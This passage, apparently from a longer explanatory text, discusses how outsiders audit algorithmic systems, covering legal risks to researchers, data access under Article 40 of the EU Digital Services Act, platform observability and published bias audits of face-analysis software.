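Personalisation makes this problem worse. A new account has no friends, purchases or past searches, so it may get results that no established user would see. Testers can measure the average effect of one fact about a user but can't reproduce a particular person's experience.

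Many important decision systems don't accept experimental inputs. To test whether a tax agency's risk score targets a certain postcode, a researcher would have to file false tax returns, which is a crime. The agency wouldn't reveal the score either, so the researcher could observe only whether an investigation followed, perhaps months later. If the agency investigated 1% of returns, even 100 matched pairs would lead to only about one investigation in each group. Similarly, a claimant in Michigan could not have experimented with the state's fraud software. For such systems, someone with legal power over the operator has to obtain the records or run the tests.

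### Legal obstacles

Outsiders who can query a system may still break the law or a contract by doing so. Perel and Elkin-Koren discuss several risks:

- **Terms of use.** Anyone who uses a site normally has to accept its terms, which may forbid false information, fake accounts, automated collection or infringing uploads.
- **Computer intrusion law.** An operator could argue that a tester who broke its terms had no permission to use its computers.
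- **Copyright.** Uploading a protected clip copies it and may display it publicly. Separate rules restrict bypassing technical protection, with exceptions that may not fit this research.
- **False notices.** Israel had no detailed statutory takedown procedure. In the United States, a sender must state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, and can be sued for a knowing misrepresentation. Repeating the experiment there with lawful clips would be riskier.

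The researchers limited the possible harm by using material made for the study. They also obtained approval from a university ethics committee and told the sites about the experiment afterwards. At a 2017 conference, Perel said the method might still violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against computer intrusion, and called for a legal safe harbour for research (The IPKat, 2017).

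The legal risk to researchers in the United States has since fallen. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a case brought by researchers who planned to create fake profiles on job sites, a federal court held that breaking a site's terms of service didn't by itself violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to use a computer system don't break the Act merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. In its 2022 charging policy, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people merely for creating fictional accounts on hiring or housing sites that prohibit them.

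These changes fall short of the safe harbour Perel requested. Prosecutors can change a charging policy, and it doesn't stop a company from suing. The Supreme Court left open whether a contract, rather than a technical barrier such as a password, can put part of a computer off limits. A platform can still close a researcher's account or claim breach of contract. Facebook said AlgorithmWatch's Instagram project violated the platform's terms. AlgorithmWatch ended the project in 2021 because, as a small organisation, it couldn't afford a long dispute with the company.

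### Data access under Article 40

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to some of the data that they would otherwise have to collect by experiment. It applies to the same very large platforms and search engines that must have yearly audits. The European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of these services in August 2026, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act.

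Researchers have two ways to request data, depending on whether it is public.

| | Public data | Non-public data |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Public posts, reactions and shares | User profiling or internal classifications of content |
| Who can apply | Qualified researchers, including some journalists and charities | Vetted researchers at research organisations |
| Who receives the application | The platform | A national regulator |
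| In operation since | 2023 | October 2025 |

*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains the second route. The regulator handles most requests because so many platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. They must also show that they need the data to study either a "systemic risk" in the EU, such as illegal content or harm to elections, or the platform's measures against such a risk.

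By September 2026, regulators had not approved any researcher's request for non-public platform data under the EU's Digital Services Act, nearly a year after applications opened. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports this from a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller, who said that regulators often return applications for several rounds of changes. A team that wants to compare five platforms needs five applications.

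Applicants must also specify the data they need, though they may not know what data a platform holds until they have access. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) warns that this could lead to refusals, and notes that platforms already delay or reject requests for public data. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data to help applicants, but Weller has found these superficial so far. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) notes that researchers may also need data to win a grant, while needing a grant to pay for the long work of obtaining the data.

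Researchers who are granted access to platform data may still not get an accurate picture. According to *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), the public data that platforms supply to researchers differs from what ordinary users see, and platforms decide which formats, accounts and historical records to include. Someone studying what teenagers see could miss the most important posts without knowing it. Experiments and donated data remain useful partly because researchers can use them to check whether the official data is complete.

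Article 40 could help researchers investigate how a large platform distributes job advertisements, but it doesn't give them access to a bank's loan model, an employer's own CV-scoring program or a government's visa system.

### Platform observability

Article 40 partly reflects a 2020 proposal by the media scholars Bernhard Rieder and Jeanette Hofmann, who argued for "platform observability" instead of more explanations of algorithms. As they see it, a platform's behaviour results from its software, staff and users together, and all three keep changing. So they want outsiders to have continuing access to data about what the platform does, preferably in real time.

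*Outside the Black Box* (Leerssen, 2024) sets out three principles. Disclosure should help society study itself as well as helping regulators find violations. Outsiders should be able to observe a platform over time rather than rely on periodic reports. Researchers and other watchdogs should get the money, skills and tools to ask their own questions, because no fixed report can cover them all.

Suppose a video site publishes a report every January on how it ranks videos, and a change in March makes it recommend more extreme ones to teenagers. Readers of the report would learn about the change ten months later, if the company mentioned it. Researchers who recorded the site's recommendations every day could notice the change within days, without knowing anything about the code.

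The Digital Services Act already requires something like this for advertising. Very large platforms must keep a public archive of their advertisements that people can search and software can query. It records who paid for each advertisement, the main criteria used to target it and statistics on the people who saw it. If the archive is accurate and detailed enough, a journalist can use it to find out whether a landlord's advertisement reached mostly men, without buying test advertisements.

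Leerssen supports the approach but identifies several tensions. Many online groups are neither clearly public nor clearly private, so giving researchers more access can reduce members' privacy. The Act also limits access to non-public data to research on systemic risks, although Rieder and Hofmann wanted outsiders to study whatever they considered important. Observability also reveals outcomes without explaining the reasons for them. Weller's account suggests that data from platforms' own experiments could help researchers learn more about causes. Platforms constantly show different versions of a feature to different users and compare the results, and researchers have asked for this data.

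### Who should do the testing

Perel and Elkin-Koren's case for involving the public is partly practical. A person whose video is removed may not know why, and has to contest the decision alone, often without legal knowledge. Tests on many sites can reveal a pattern that no single uploader could see. The case is also democratic, because tinkering gives the public some evidence to use in arguments over the limits of free speech. In *Speech Contestation by Design*, Elkin-Koren and Perel (2023) argue that people work out those limits by arguing over them, and that they have less room to do so when AI filters replace legal procedures.

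But most tinkering starts after a system is in use, so it shares the main weakness of after-the-fact audits. It also gives the work to people who don't control the system and may already have suffered from it. Erickson and Kretschmer call tinkering slow and resource-intensive, and want laws that make platforms report better data. In The Regulatory Review, Talbert objects that public disclosure can shift enforcement from a regulator to people who aren't accountable for the outcome, and the same objection applies to tinkering. Talbert would instead strengthen regulators, for instance by making operators report harmful outcomes.

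The objection about timing is weaker when the system is available before an organisation uses it. An employer could use its own instructions and job descriptions to run Gao and colleagues' test on a language model before the model judged any applicants. The objection about the burden is harder to answer. Outsiders can show that something is wrong, but they can't order the operator to correct it or compensate the people harmed, so they depend on publicity, a court or a regulator.

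Publishing the results of an outside test can lead companies to improve their systems. In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's sex from a photo. The error rates for darker-skinned women were 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM. All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test, the rates had fallen to 1.5%, 4.1% and 17.0%. Amazon and Kairos, which the first test hadn't covered, had rates of 31.4% and 22.5%. The difference suggests that the public comparison prompted the improvements, though nobody had measured Amazon's and Kairos's earlier rates.

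Those companies sold their programs to customers who could compare them and choose another supplier. People judged by a tax agency or an employer's hiring software usually have no such choice, so a bad test result puts less pressure on the operator. Perel and Elkin-Koren told the Israeli sites about their experiment afterward, but there appears to be no published evidence that any site changed how it handled complaints.
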